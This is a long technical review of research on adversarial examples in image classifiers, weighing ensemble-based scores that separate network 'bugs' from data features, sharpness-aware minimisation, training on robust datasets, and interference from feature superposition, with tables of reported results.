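Suppose the ensemble gives a typical cat 97% for "cat" and 3% for "dog", and a typical dog the reverse. With logarithms to base 2, the distance between those outputs is 0.90. An attacker alters a picture of a cat so that a separate network classifies it as a dog. If the ensemble still gives the altered picture 96% for "cat", its output has moved by 0.023 and the score is about 0.03, so the perturbation looks like a bug of the attacked network. If the ensemble instead gives the picture 95% for "dog", the distance is 0.87 and the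 score is 0.97, which means the attack changed the ensemble's output almost as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would.

Attacks can also score between these two cases. If the ensemble's probability for "cat" fell to 60%, it would still classify the picture correctly, but the score would be 0.46. Crawford and colleagues report the share of attacks scoring below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. In this example, the probability for "cat" can fall only to about 92% under even the loosest cut-off. Many perturbations that fail to fool the ensemble would therefore score above 0.10.

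### Shares at different attack sizes

Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD under an L∞ limit, and scored only the attacks that changed the network's prediction. They repeated this with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, and in that case the four comparison networks were adversarially trained too.

| Network | ε | Accuracy under attack | Scores below 0.01 | Scores below 0.05 | Scores below 0.10 |
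|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
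| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

They conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than data features do, and that gradient-based attacks tend to use features once the allowed perturbation is large enough. They find this plausible because predictive patterns strongly influence the loss throughout training.

These percentages are shares of successful attacks, and the number of successful attacks also changes with ε. The ordinary network classified 94.1% of unperturbed images correctly, so the attack at 1/255 succeeded on roughly 28% of all test images. Attacks scoring below 0.10, the apparent bugs, therefore affected about 18% of test images. The same calculation gives about 36% at 3/255 and 14% at 5/255.

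The 0.2% at 8/255 describes only the perturbations PGD finds, so it is little evidence of how many bugs exist. Any perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, so the small bugs still exist at the larger size. Nakkiran's attack, which searched for non-transferring perturbations, found one for nearly every image at 8/255.

Perturbation size alone may also explain part of the decline. Suppose an attack lowers the ensemble's log-odds for "cat" over "dog" by 0.9 for every 1/255 of perturbation. A perturbation of 1/255 lowers the probability of "cat" from 97% to 93%, for a score of about 0.09. A perturbation of 8/255 in the same direction lowers it from 97% to 2%, for a score of about 1. Both perturbations contain the same mixture of data features and quirks of the attacked network, but a cut-off of 0.10 would class only the smaller one as a bug.

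Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, using two attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the resulting examples hardly transferred. They did not even fool a version of the attacked network saved at epoch 80 of 100. The two versions had presumably learned much the same features, so a slight shift in the decision boundary was probably enough to stop the transfer. To check whether this affects the ensemble score, one could enlarge the 1/255 perturbations eightfold, keep their directions and score them again.

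At 5/255, the adversarially trained network has a larger share of low scores than the ordinary one, 42.8% against 14.5%, but far fewer attacks succeed against it. A fairer comparison uses attack sizes that succeed about equally often. Attacks of 1/255 on the ordinary network and 8/255 on the adversarially trained network each succeed on a little over a quarter of test images. At those sizes, the share of scores below 0.10 is 64.3% for the ordinary network and 36.6% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training apparently protects against bugs as well as making data features harder to alter, as Crawford and colleagues also conclude.

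Part of that difference could come from the comparison networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers tend to be sensitive in the same regions of an image, even when their designs differ, and that attacks transfer better among them than among ordinary classifiers. If adversarial training gives five networks the same fault, an attack on that fault will get a high score without altering any data feature. Alternatively, these networks may have more features in common. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) favours this explanation because it found that attacks made against robust classifiers also transfer better to ordinary ones.

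Crawford and colleagues repeated the measurements with a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house-number digits. For the ordinary network, the share of scores below 0.10 was 34.7% at 3/255, 21.5% at 5/255, 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. For the adversarially trained network, it fell from 14.2% at 5/255 to 1.3% at 32/255. The trend is the same as on CIFAR-10, but the share of attacks counted as bugs depends heavily on the cut-off. At 3/255, only 0.4% of attacks on the ordinary network scored below 0.01, the strictest cut-off, compared with 34.7% below 0.10.

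### Random flips, crops and colour changes

During training, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the images and changed their colours. This encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive such changes. If a perturbation works through data features, the network should therefore keep giving the wrong answer after the same kinds of changes to the attacked image.

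They tested this at ε = 16/255 with ordinary PGD examples and with examples built not to transfer, using Nakkiran's method. After the random changes, 95.1% of the ordinary examples kept their target label and 4.5% returned to the true one. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples kept their target label, while 85.7% returned to the true one. Nakkiran's attack has no term that rewards sensitivity to random changes, so the result is separate evidence that these perturbations exploit something unusual about one network's response to one exact arrangement of pixels.

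The check is weaker evidence for the shares in the table. Only 0.2% of ordinary PGD examples scored below 0.10 at 8/255, so practically none would at 16/255. The check therefore compares high-scoring ordinary examples with purpose-built bugs, and doesn't test the low-scoring ordinary examples that Crawford and colleagues counted at 1/255. A crop might undo those because they had barely crossed the decision boundary. The evidence from relabelled training has the same gap, because it also comes from perturbations built not to transfer. Training new networks on low-scoring and high-scoring PGD examples of equal size would test the score much more directly.

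Crawford and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an attack's survival under random changes could measure whether it uses data features. This measure would not require an ensemble, but it works only for networks trained with such changes, and the result depends heavily on how strong the changes are.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Crawford and colleagues also plotted how the loss for the wrong label changes when the attacked image moves in random directions. The loss formed a narrow pit around a low-scoring example, so a small random change could undo the attack, but it curved about as gently around a high-scoring example as around an unperturbed photograph. They therefore asked whether a training method that avoids sharp changes in the loss would also remove bugs.

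Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method. At each update, it first moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at this worse position and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find weights w for which the loss stays low after any small change v of length up to r:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le r} L(w+v,x,y)\Big]$$

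Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) but changes the image instead of the weights. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM alone makes networks somewhat more robust. In one comparison, it raised accuracy under an L2 attack of size 32/255 from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with L2 perturbations reached 57.5% under attack but only 64.2% on ordinary images.

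Zhang and colleagues explained the gain by arguing that SAM, like adversarial training, shifts a network towards robust features. They proved this for a linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak non-robust ones, each of average strength η. Adversarial training with limit ε multiplies the relative weight of the robust feature by η/(η − ε). SAM with weight changes of up to ε multiplies it by roughly 1 + 2ε²/3, so the shift is slight when the weight changes are small. For example, if η is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM raises it by 0.7%.

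Crawford and colleagues reached a different explanation by scoring attacks on SAM-trained networks, again with four comparison networks trained in the same way.

| Dataset and ε | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, SAM | Scores below 0.10, ordinary training | Scores below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
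| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| SVHN, 3/255 | 47.7% | 64.0% | 34.7% | 0.2% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.5% | 29.4% | 21.5% | 0.1% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 4.0% | 8.3% | 10.3% | 0.0% |

At the strictest cut-off, the share for CIFAR-10 at 1/255 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%.

Crawford and colleagues then measured how robust the data features were. They perturbed each image using only the ensemble's gradients, which they assumed follow data features, and recorded the smallest perturbation that also fooled the network under test. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of this perturbation was 0.38 for the ordinary network, 0.38 for the SAM-trained one and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. On SVHN, the averages were 0.65, 0.59 and 1.03, in the same order. SAM had evidently not made the features more robust by this measure, so they concluded that it protects against bugs specifically.

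A rough count at the smallest attack size, 1/255, supports the idea that SAM removed bugs and did little else. Assuming the SAM-trained CIFAR-10 network was also about 94% accurate on ordinary images, attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from about 18% of test images to 4%, while attacks with higher scores stayed at around 10% or 11%.

The evidence is less clear at 3/255. The attack still succeeded on nearly all images, so most images that no longer had a low-scoring attack had a higher-scoring one instead. PGD may have switched to data features when the bugs were gone. But SAM may also have made separately trained networks more alike, in which case the same perturbation would affect more of them and score higher.

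Sharpness could also affect transfer without any connection to data features. Designers of transferable attacks look for flat regions of the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) explains that examples in these regions depend less on the exact decision boundary of any one network. Such examples can therefore tolerate small differences between networks, whether they exploit features or bugs. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports that flatness improves transfer in experiments, but that the theoretical reason remains under-explored.

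The measured sharpness of the loss also depends on how far the attack has gone. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) tracked the curvature of the loss during a ten-step PGD attack. It peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong answer. Their measure is proportional to the sum of p(1 − p) over the class probabilities p. That sum falls from 0.5 when two classes have 50% each to about 0.02 when one has 99% and the other 1%.

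Walter and colleagues measured how the loss responds to changes in the last layer's weights, while Crawford and colleagues plotted how it responds to changes in the image, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, an example that has only just crossed the decision boundary may look sharp whether it uses a bug or a feature. To link sharpness to bugs, one would have to compare low-scoring and high-scoring examples on which the attacked network is equally confident.

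### Whether agreement between networks identifies data features

The score depends on the assumption that perturbations which affect identically designed networks contain data features, and it can be wrong in both directions. The same perturbation can fool these networks because they share a fault. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that one type of untargeted attack transferred almost perfectly between shallower and deeper versions of the same design, but often much less well to other designs. Some shared weaknesses may come from the design. With an ensemble of ResNet-50s, these would count as data features, so bugs would look rarer than they are. Weaknesses that come from the training objective could cause the same problem, since Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between paradigms. So could weaknesses that come from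 overlapping internal features, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines.

Two networks can also respond to different real features in the same image. Waseda and colleagues designed perturbations to make two networks assign the same image to different, randomly chosen wrong classes, and over 90% of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. They then ran the relabelled-training test twice on the perturbed images, once with each set of wrong labels. In one experiment, the attacked networks were two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights that differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the images. New networks trained on either set of labels reached between 50% and 59% accuracy on ordinary images. Each perturbed image evidently contained learnable features of both wrong classes, and the two nearly identical networks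 had responded to different ones.

These examples would get high ensemble scores if other networks also changed their answers. But they show that a perturbation can alter data features that matter more to one network than to another with the same design. If the ensemble gave those features little weight, the perturbation would get a low score and wrongly count as a bug.

When Waseda and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 together, the results varied even more. A new VGG-16 trained on the attacked images, with the labels meant for the attacked VGG-16, reached 71.0% accuracy on ordinary images. A new ResNet-18 trained on the same images and labels reached 10.2%, no better than guessing. Unless that training run failed, the images contained features that a VGG-16 could learn easily and a ResNet-18 could not. An experimenter who used only ResNets would have called those perturbations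 bugs.

The estimate is also coarse because it uses only four comparison networks. In the cat and dog example, a perturbation that completely fooled one of the four and left the others unaffected would score about 0.33, so a perturbation must fool none of them to score below 0.10. But a perturbation that fools a fifth of all such networks would fool none of the four in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Some low-scoring examples may therefore transfer fairly often.

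Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum, and they do not claim that the cut-offs mark a natural boundary. They also warn that the assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. Their tables count only scores close to 0 as bugs. An attack that scores 0.3 is outside every cut-off, even though it changes the ensemble's output much less than a real change of class would.

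### Other ways of sorting adversarial examples

Waseda and colleagues sorted attacks by whether a second network gives the right answer, makes the same mistake as the attacked network, or makes a different mistake. In one test on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a targeted attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 4,586. A VGG-16 classified 3,910 of those correctly, made the same mistake on 426 and made a different one on 250. Unlike the ensemble score, this method records which class the second network chose. But Waseda and colleagues attribute both kinds of mistake to non-robust features and leave open whether another mechanism contributes.

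Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sorted a network's internal units, rather than its adversarial examples, into robust and non-robust. They added random noise to each unit in the last convolutional layer, choosing the amount for each unit by balancing a low loss on the correct label against a penalty for noise that departed from the unit's natural variation. Units that could tolerate noise above a set threshold counted as robust, and the rest as non-robust.

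On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG-16 classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly. With only the robust units active, accuracy was 99.9%, and it stayed at 99.4% under PGD. With only the non-robust units active, it was 34.8%, and PGD reduced it to 20.6%. The robust units alone probably scored higher than the whole network because the method uses each image's correct label to decide which units to keep, so the 99.9% is weak evidence of how well those units would classify a new image.

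The method also classifies every unit as either robust or non-robust, with no category for bugs, so a unit that reacted only to a fault in the network would count as a non-robust feature. The ensemble score does allow for perturbations that use no data feature, but a brief search found no published replication or rebuttal of it up to October 2026.

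## Why training on robust images leaves classifiers fragile

If adversarial examples came only from non-robust features, a network that never saw such features should be robust without special training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary classifier on a robust dataset. This made the classifier much harder to fool, but it was still far more fragile than an adversarially trained network. Later experiments found larger shortfalls in robustness. To explain the remaining fragility, Li and colleagues infer a weakness in the networks themselves, while Crawford and colleagues argue that non-robust features return during training.

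### Building the robust dataset

Let $F_C$ be the features that an adversarially trained network C uses, which are the activations in its second-to-last layer. Ilyas and colleagues wanted a new distribution of images, $\mathcal{D}_R$, in which only those features predict the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_R}[\,y\,f(x)\,] = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,y\,f(x)\,] & \text{if } f \in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

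To approximate the first line, they optimised a starting image until C's internal representation of it matched that of a training image, the procedure Li and colleagues later borrowed. For the second line, they picked the starting image at random, so its own features have no systematic connection to the new label. This works only if the optimisation does not change any feature outside $F_C$, which they assumed.

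They then trained networks on the new images in the ordinary way and attacked them with PGD on the normal CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Ordinary images | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from photographs | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
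| Adversarial, normal images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Training on images built the same way from an ordinary network gave only 0.82% robust accuracy at ε = 0.25, so the construction alone doesn't produce robustness. Changing the training images evidently matters a great deal, but at ε = 0.5 training on the robust dataset gives less than half the robustness of adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues attributed the shortfall to two ordinary problems in machine learning. At ε = 0.25, accuracy under attack was 77.33% on the robust images used for training, 62.49% on new robust images and 48.27% on normal test images. The network lost about 15 points because it had not fully generalised from its training set, and another 14 because robust images differ from normal photographs. Neither loss has to involve a bug, though overfitting can cause bugs, as the experiments with wrong labels showed.

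### Attacks that reduce the robustness to zero

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They used a ResNet-50, adversarially trained under an L∞ limit, to build a robust version of CIFAR-10, then trained four smaller networks on that dataset. All attacks below had a limit of 8/255. The last column gives results for the same network designs after adversarial training on normal images.

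| Network | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

PGD failed against the first three networks mainly because they were overconfident. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 30, 5 and 0 before converting them to probabilities. The wrong classes then have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹¹, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is roughly that small. Once the gap between the scores reaches about 100, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make the gradient exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

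AutoAttack includes attacks with a loss that avoids this problem. In its untargeted form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class i, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −25/30, or about −0.83. It would be the same if every score were ten times smaller, so confidence alone can't hide the direction of attack. On the three-layer network, a gradient attack using cross-entropy left 52.18% accuracy, a targeted attack using this kind of loss left 0.00%, and random search without gradients left 0.01%.

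Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that the robustness reported in 2019 was illusory, but their evidence comes from networks they trained themselves and does not establish this for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues had also tested the original with a 1,000-step attack that compares raw scores, and its accuracy was about 48%, the same as under PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose learning rates by accuracy under PGD, which favours networks on which PGD fails, whether they are robust or merely overconfident.

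They also tested the robust images that Ilyas and colleagues had published, using almost the same L2 limits as in 2019. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was between 7% and 26% at ε = 0.25 and between 0.2% and 7% at ε = 0.5. These figures are well below those from 2019, but the networks again had different designs and were trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data without augmentation.

### The effect of data augmentation

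Li and colleagues criticised Tsilivis and colleagues for leaving out data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops. To measure how much it matters, they trained networks on a robust dataset with different augmentations and tested them with AutoAttack, apparently with the limits they used elsewhere, 0.5 for L2 and 4/255 for L∞.

| Augmentation | Ordinary images | L2 AutoAttack | L∞ AutoAttack |
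|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With all three augmentations, accuracy under the L2 attack is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues, who also used augmentation, reported for PGD at the same limit. For the L∞ attack, Li and colleagues found that accuracy was only slightly higher under PGD with 1,000 steps (14.35%) than under AutoAttack (12.37%). Much of the 2019 robustness therefore seems to have been real, although it was modest and disappears under larger perturbations.

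Augmentation roughly tripled accuracy under the L∞ attack without changing the stored images, so the fragility of these networks must depend partly on how they are trained, not only on the features in the dataset. Better generalisation could account for much of the gain, since Ilyas and colleagues had found that poor generalisation explained about half of the drop in robustness between training images and normal test images.

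### A weakness beyond the data

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability may not come from the data alone, and that defences may have to address weaknesses in both the data and the model. They support this with encoders trained without labels. When these were trained on robust images built from an adversarially trained supervised network, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.23% for contrastive learning and 2.73% for masked image modelling. The same kinds of encoder trained on robust images did much better without an attack.

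However, supervised learning reached only 3.52% in the same comparison, and almost nothing trained on this dataset was robust. The 12.37% quoted above comes from robust images built with an L2-trained source network, so comparing it with the self-supervised results would exaggerate the difference between paradigms.

Li and colleagues also write that there is so far no evidence that real datasets contain robust features that work across paradigms. Within supervised learning, adversarially trained networks are evidence of robust features, because the output of such a network still predicts the label for most attacked photographs. The 2019 definition of a robust feature requires little more than that.

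The shortfall is evidence of a weakness in the model only if we also assume that the robust images contain no non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues dispute that assumption.

### Scoring attacks on networks trained with robust images

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50s, data augmentation and targeted PGD under an L∞ limit. The network trained on robust images classified 84.5% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy at 8/255 was 12.7% with training on robust images and 63.2% with adversarial training.

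Crawford and colleagues then scored the successful attacks by how much they changed the output of four similarly trained networks. If the shortfall in robustness arose because robust images don't protect against bugs, most of the attacks responsible for it should have low scores. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, only 9.6% scored below 0.10. They infer that the network had learned non-robust features again.

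Their figures for smaller perturbations support this less clearly. The table below, calculated from their results, shows low-scoring and higher-scoring attacks as shares of all test images. It assumes that the number of successful attacks equals the drop in accuracy.

| ε | Low scores, robust images | Low scores, adversarial training | Higher scores, robust images | Higher scores, adversarial training |
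|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 17% | at most 5% | 25% | at most 5% |
| 5/255 | 23% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 10% | 75% | 17% |

At 8/255, higher-scoring attacks account for the entire difference between the two networks. But at 3/255 and 5/255, many more low-scoring attacks also succeed against the network trained on robust images, and they make up about 30% of its additional failures. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, then, adversarial training protects against some bugs that training on robust images does not. Those bugs still exist at 8/255, and larger perturbations tend to score higher whatever they contain, so the 9.6% probably understates the role of bugs.

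The comparison networks were also trained on robust images. Constructing those images may have added patterns that match the labels there but not in real photographs. All five networks could learn such a pattern, and an attack that used it would score as if it altered a data feature.

### The second-order dataset

As a further check, Crawford and colleagues built a second-order robust dataset by repeating the matching procedure with the network trained on robust images in place of the adversarially trained one. If this network had learned only robust features, altering a ship until the network represented it as a deer should have required visible deer shapes. Instead, the altered pictures still looked like their starting images, much as they do in a non-robust dataset.

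Faint changes are therefore enough to alter this network's internal representation almost completely. Crawford and colleagues take this as confirmation that the network relies on non-robust features. But bugs could have the same effect, since a faulty network would also let an optimiser reach the deer representation through faint, meaningless changes. The comparison was also visual and did not measure what another network could learn from the images.

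Training a new network on the second-order images would help decide between the two explanations. Most of these images look like one class but are labelled as another, so this would be a form of the relabelled-training test.

### How non-robust features could return

Crawford and colleagues explain this fragility by entanglement, meaning that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* distinguishes two kinds of non-robust feature. One responds to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, and the other responds to a small part of a larger, recognisable pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. Removing the first kind would leave the image of the cat intact, but removing the second would also damage the robust feature.

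To look for entangled features, the researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, which should teach mainly non-robust features, then tested the networks on robust images. If non-robust features were all separate artefacts, accuracy should have been no better than chance. The ranges below cover robust images built from source networks adversarially trained at L2 limits between 1/16 and 1.

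| Dataset and labels | Ordinary test images | Robust test images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed permutation of labels | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, random labels | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, fixed permutation of labels | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The random-label result on CIFAR-10 is close to what Goh obtained from leaked robust features alone, so leakage might explain it. With permuted labels, which largely exclude leakage, the CIFAR-10 networks did only slightly better than chance, but the ImageNet networks were about twice as accurate as chance. Some of this above-chance accuracy could come from fragile patterns that the adversarially trained source network still used. More robust source networks should use fewer of these patterns, but accuracy did not fall steadily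 as the source became more robust.

A simple case shows how entanglement can leave a classifier fragile even when it is trained on a robust dataset. Suppose each input has 100 coordinates, and each coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can change the input by up to 3 in L2 norm. A classifier that sums all 100 coordinates and divides by 10 has an average signal of 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attack can reduce the signal only to 7, so the classifier almost never fails.

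Another classifier uses only four of the coordinates. Adding them and dividing by 2 gives a signal of 2 with the same noise, giving 97.7% accuracy on ordinary inputs. Under attack, the signal falls to −1 and accuracy to 16%. The four coordinates form a useful, non-robust feature, but they are also part of the robust one, so removing every such subset from the data would remove the robust feature too. Ordinary training might settle on a fairly small subset, because the loss can't fall much further once a classifier is accurate on its training data, while adversarial training would keep adding coordinates.

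In this example, the attack changes a real feature of the data, so the shortfall involves no adversarial bug. Yet the data also allow a robust classifier, and training produced the fragile one instead. Crawford and colleagues write that features "are not uniquely defined by the task" but depend on how a network processes its input. This view is closer to Li and colleagues' emphasis on the model than the disagreement over bugs suggests.

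The shortfall is evidence against the idea that a training set can guarantee robustness whatever the training method. By itself, it isn't enough to show that bugs are the cause, because entangled features, poor generalisation and the difference between robust images and photographs could each produce a shortfall. Estimating the contribution of bugs directly would require applying Nakkiran's attack to networks trained on robust images and to adversarially trained ones, then comparing the size of the perturbations needed to fool each network without fooling others.

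## Interference inside the network as a source of errors that transfer

Perturbations that fool only one network are the clearest examples of bugs. But a bug could also transfer between separately trained networks that share a fault. One possible shared fault comes from superposition, in which a network represents more internal features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. An internal feature is a property of the network rather than of the images. It is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept, such as fur or a class label.

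### Superposition and interference

Let h be the activations of one layer. If concept i has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and is present with strength $a_i$, then h is the sum of all the terms $a_i v_i$. Later layers can read the strength of concept j by projecting h onto its direction:

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\big(v_j^{\top}v_i\big)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other concepts. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but an n-dimensional space has room for only n such directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations.

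On natural inputs most concepts are absent, so only a few terms contribute to the sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) explains that a ReLU with a negative bias can also remove small amounts of interference. An attacker can overcome both protections by slightly activating many overlapping features, with signs that make their effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

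### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose each input lists the evidence for four classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A network stores the classes in two dimensions, as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The evidence (1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5) produces the activations (1 − 0.3, 0.4 − 0.5) = (0.7, −0.1). The scores for the four classes are 0.7, −0.1, −0.7 and 0.1, so the network correctly outputs class 1.

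An attacker now lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 by 0.21 and raises the evidence for classes 2 and 3 by 0.21. The new input is (0.79, 0.61, 0.51, 0.29), in which class 1 still has the most evidence. But the activations are (0.28, 0.32), so class 1 scores 0.28, class 2 scores 0.32, and the network outputs class 2.

Half of this shift comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. The network stores class 3 as the opposite of class 1, so evidence for class 3 counts against class 1. If the network had a separate dimension for each of the four classes, the scores would equal the evidence, and any change that flipped the network's answer would also change the true class.

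The same perturbation fools any network with this arrangement, even if all four directions are rotated by the same angle, because rotation leaves the scores unchanged. The perturbation has no effect on a network that stores class 4 opposite class 1 and class 3 opposite class 2. That network represents both the original and the altered input as (0.5, 0.1) and classifies both as class 1.

### Predicting attacks from the arrangement

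Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on larger versions of this task. They could recompute the true class after each attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the true class did not. In their networks, one linear layer $W_e$ compresses the input into m activations, and a second gives each class c the score $w_c^{\top}h$. They proved that, among perturbations δ of a fixed L2 length, the one that most raises class t relative to class s satisfies

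$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

In the four-class example, $w_2 - w_1$ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four class directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, which match the signs of the attack above.

PGD found almost the same perturbations as those predicted. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Adding a ReLU to the output of the two larger networks did not change their values.

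This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The loss gradient in a linear network is always $W_e^{\top}$ times a weighted combination of the class vectors. When two classes dominate, that combination is close to $w_t - w_s$ whether or not the class vectors overlap. Shi and colleagues also warn that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. In a network with as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The larger number of wrong classes can't explain the whole fall, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions was still 87.2% accurate under attack.

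Stevinson and colleagues then varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together. Networks arrange classes to limit interference between those that often occur together, so stronger correlations allow fewer arrangements. The similarities below are for six classes in two dimensions.

| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of arrangements across training runs | Attacks that transferred |
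|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 0.18 | 5% |
| Correlated within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated between neighbours in a ring of classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer increased as the arrangements converged, but the three conditions differ in their data as well as their arrangements. In the ring condition, evidence for neighbouring classes often appears together, which may make some wrong answers easy to produce in any network. Comparing networks that learned different arrangements from the same data would separate the effect of the arrangements from that of the data.

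### Vision transformers

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a series of patches. They measured how much each attack changed each class's score and compared that change with the overlap between the class's vector and $w_t - w_s$. They left out the source and target classes because the attacks are designed to change those scores.

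On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50s showed the same trend. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the class vectors.

Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because the scores are linear functions of the activations in the narrow layer. When that layer has only two activations, anything that moves a truck's representation towards "car" must also change the other eight scores in roughly the pattern that the final layer sets. Since these changes follow from the movement of the representation, the correlation does not explain why a tiny change to the pixels moved it so far.

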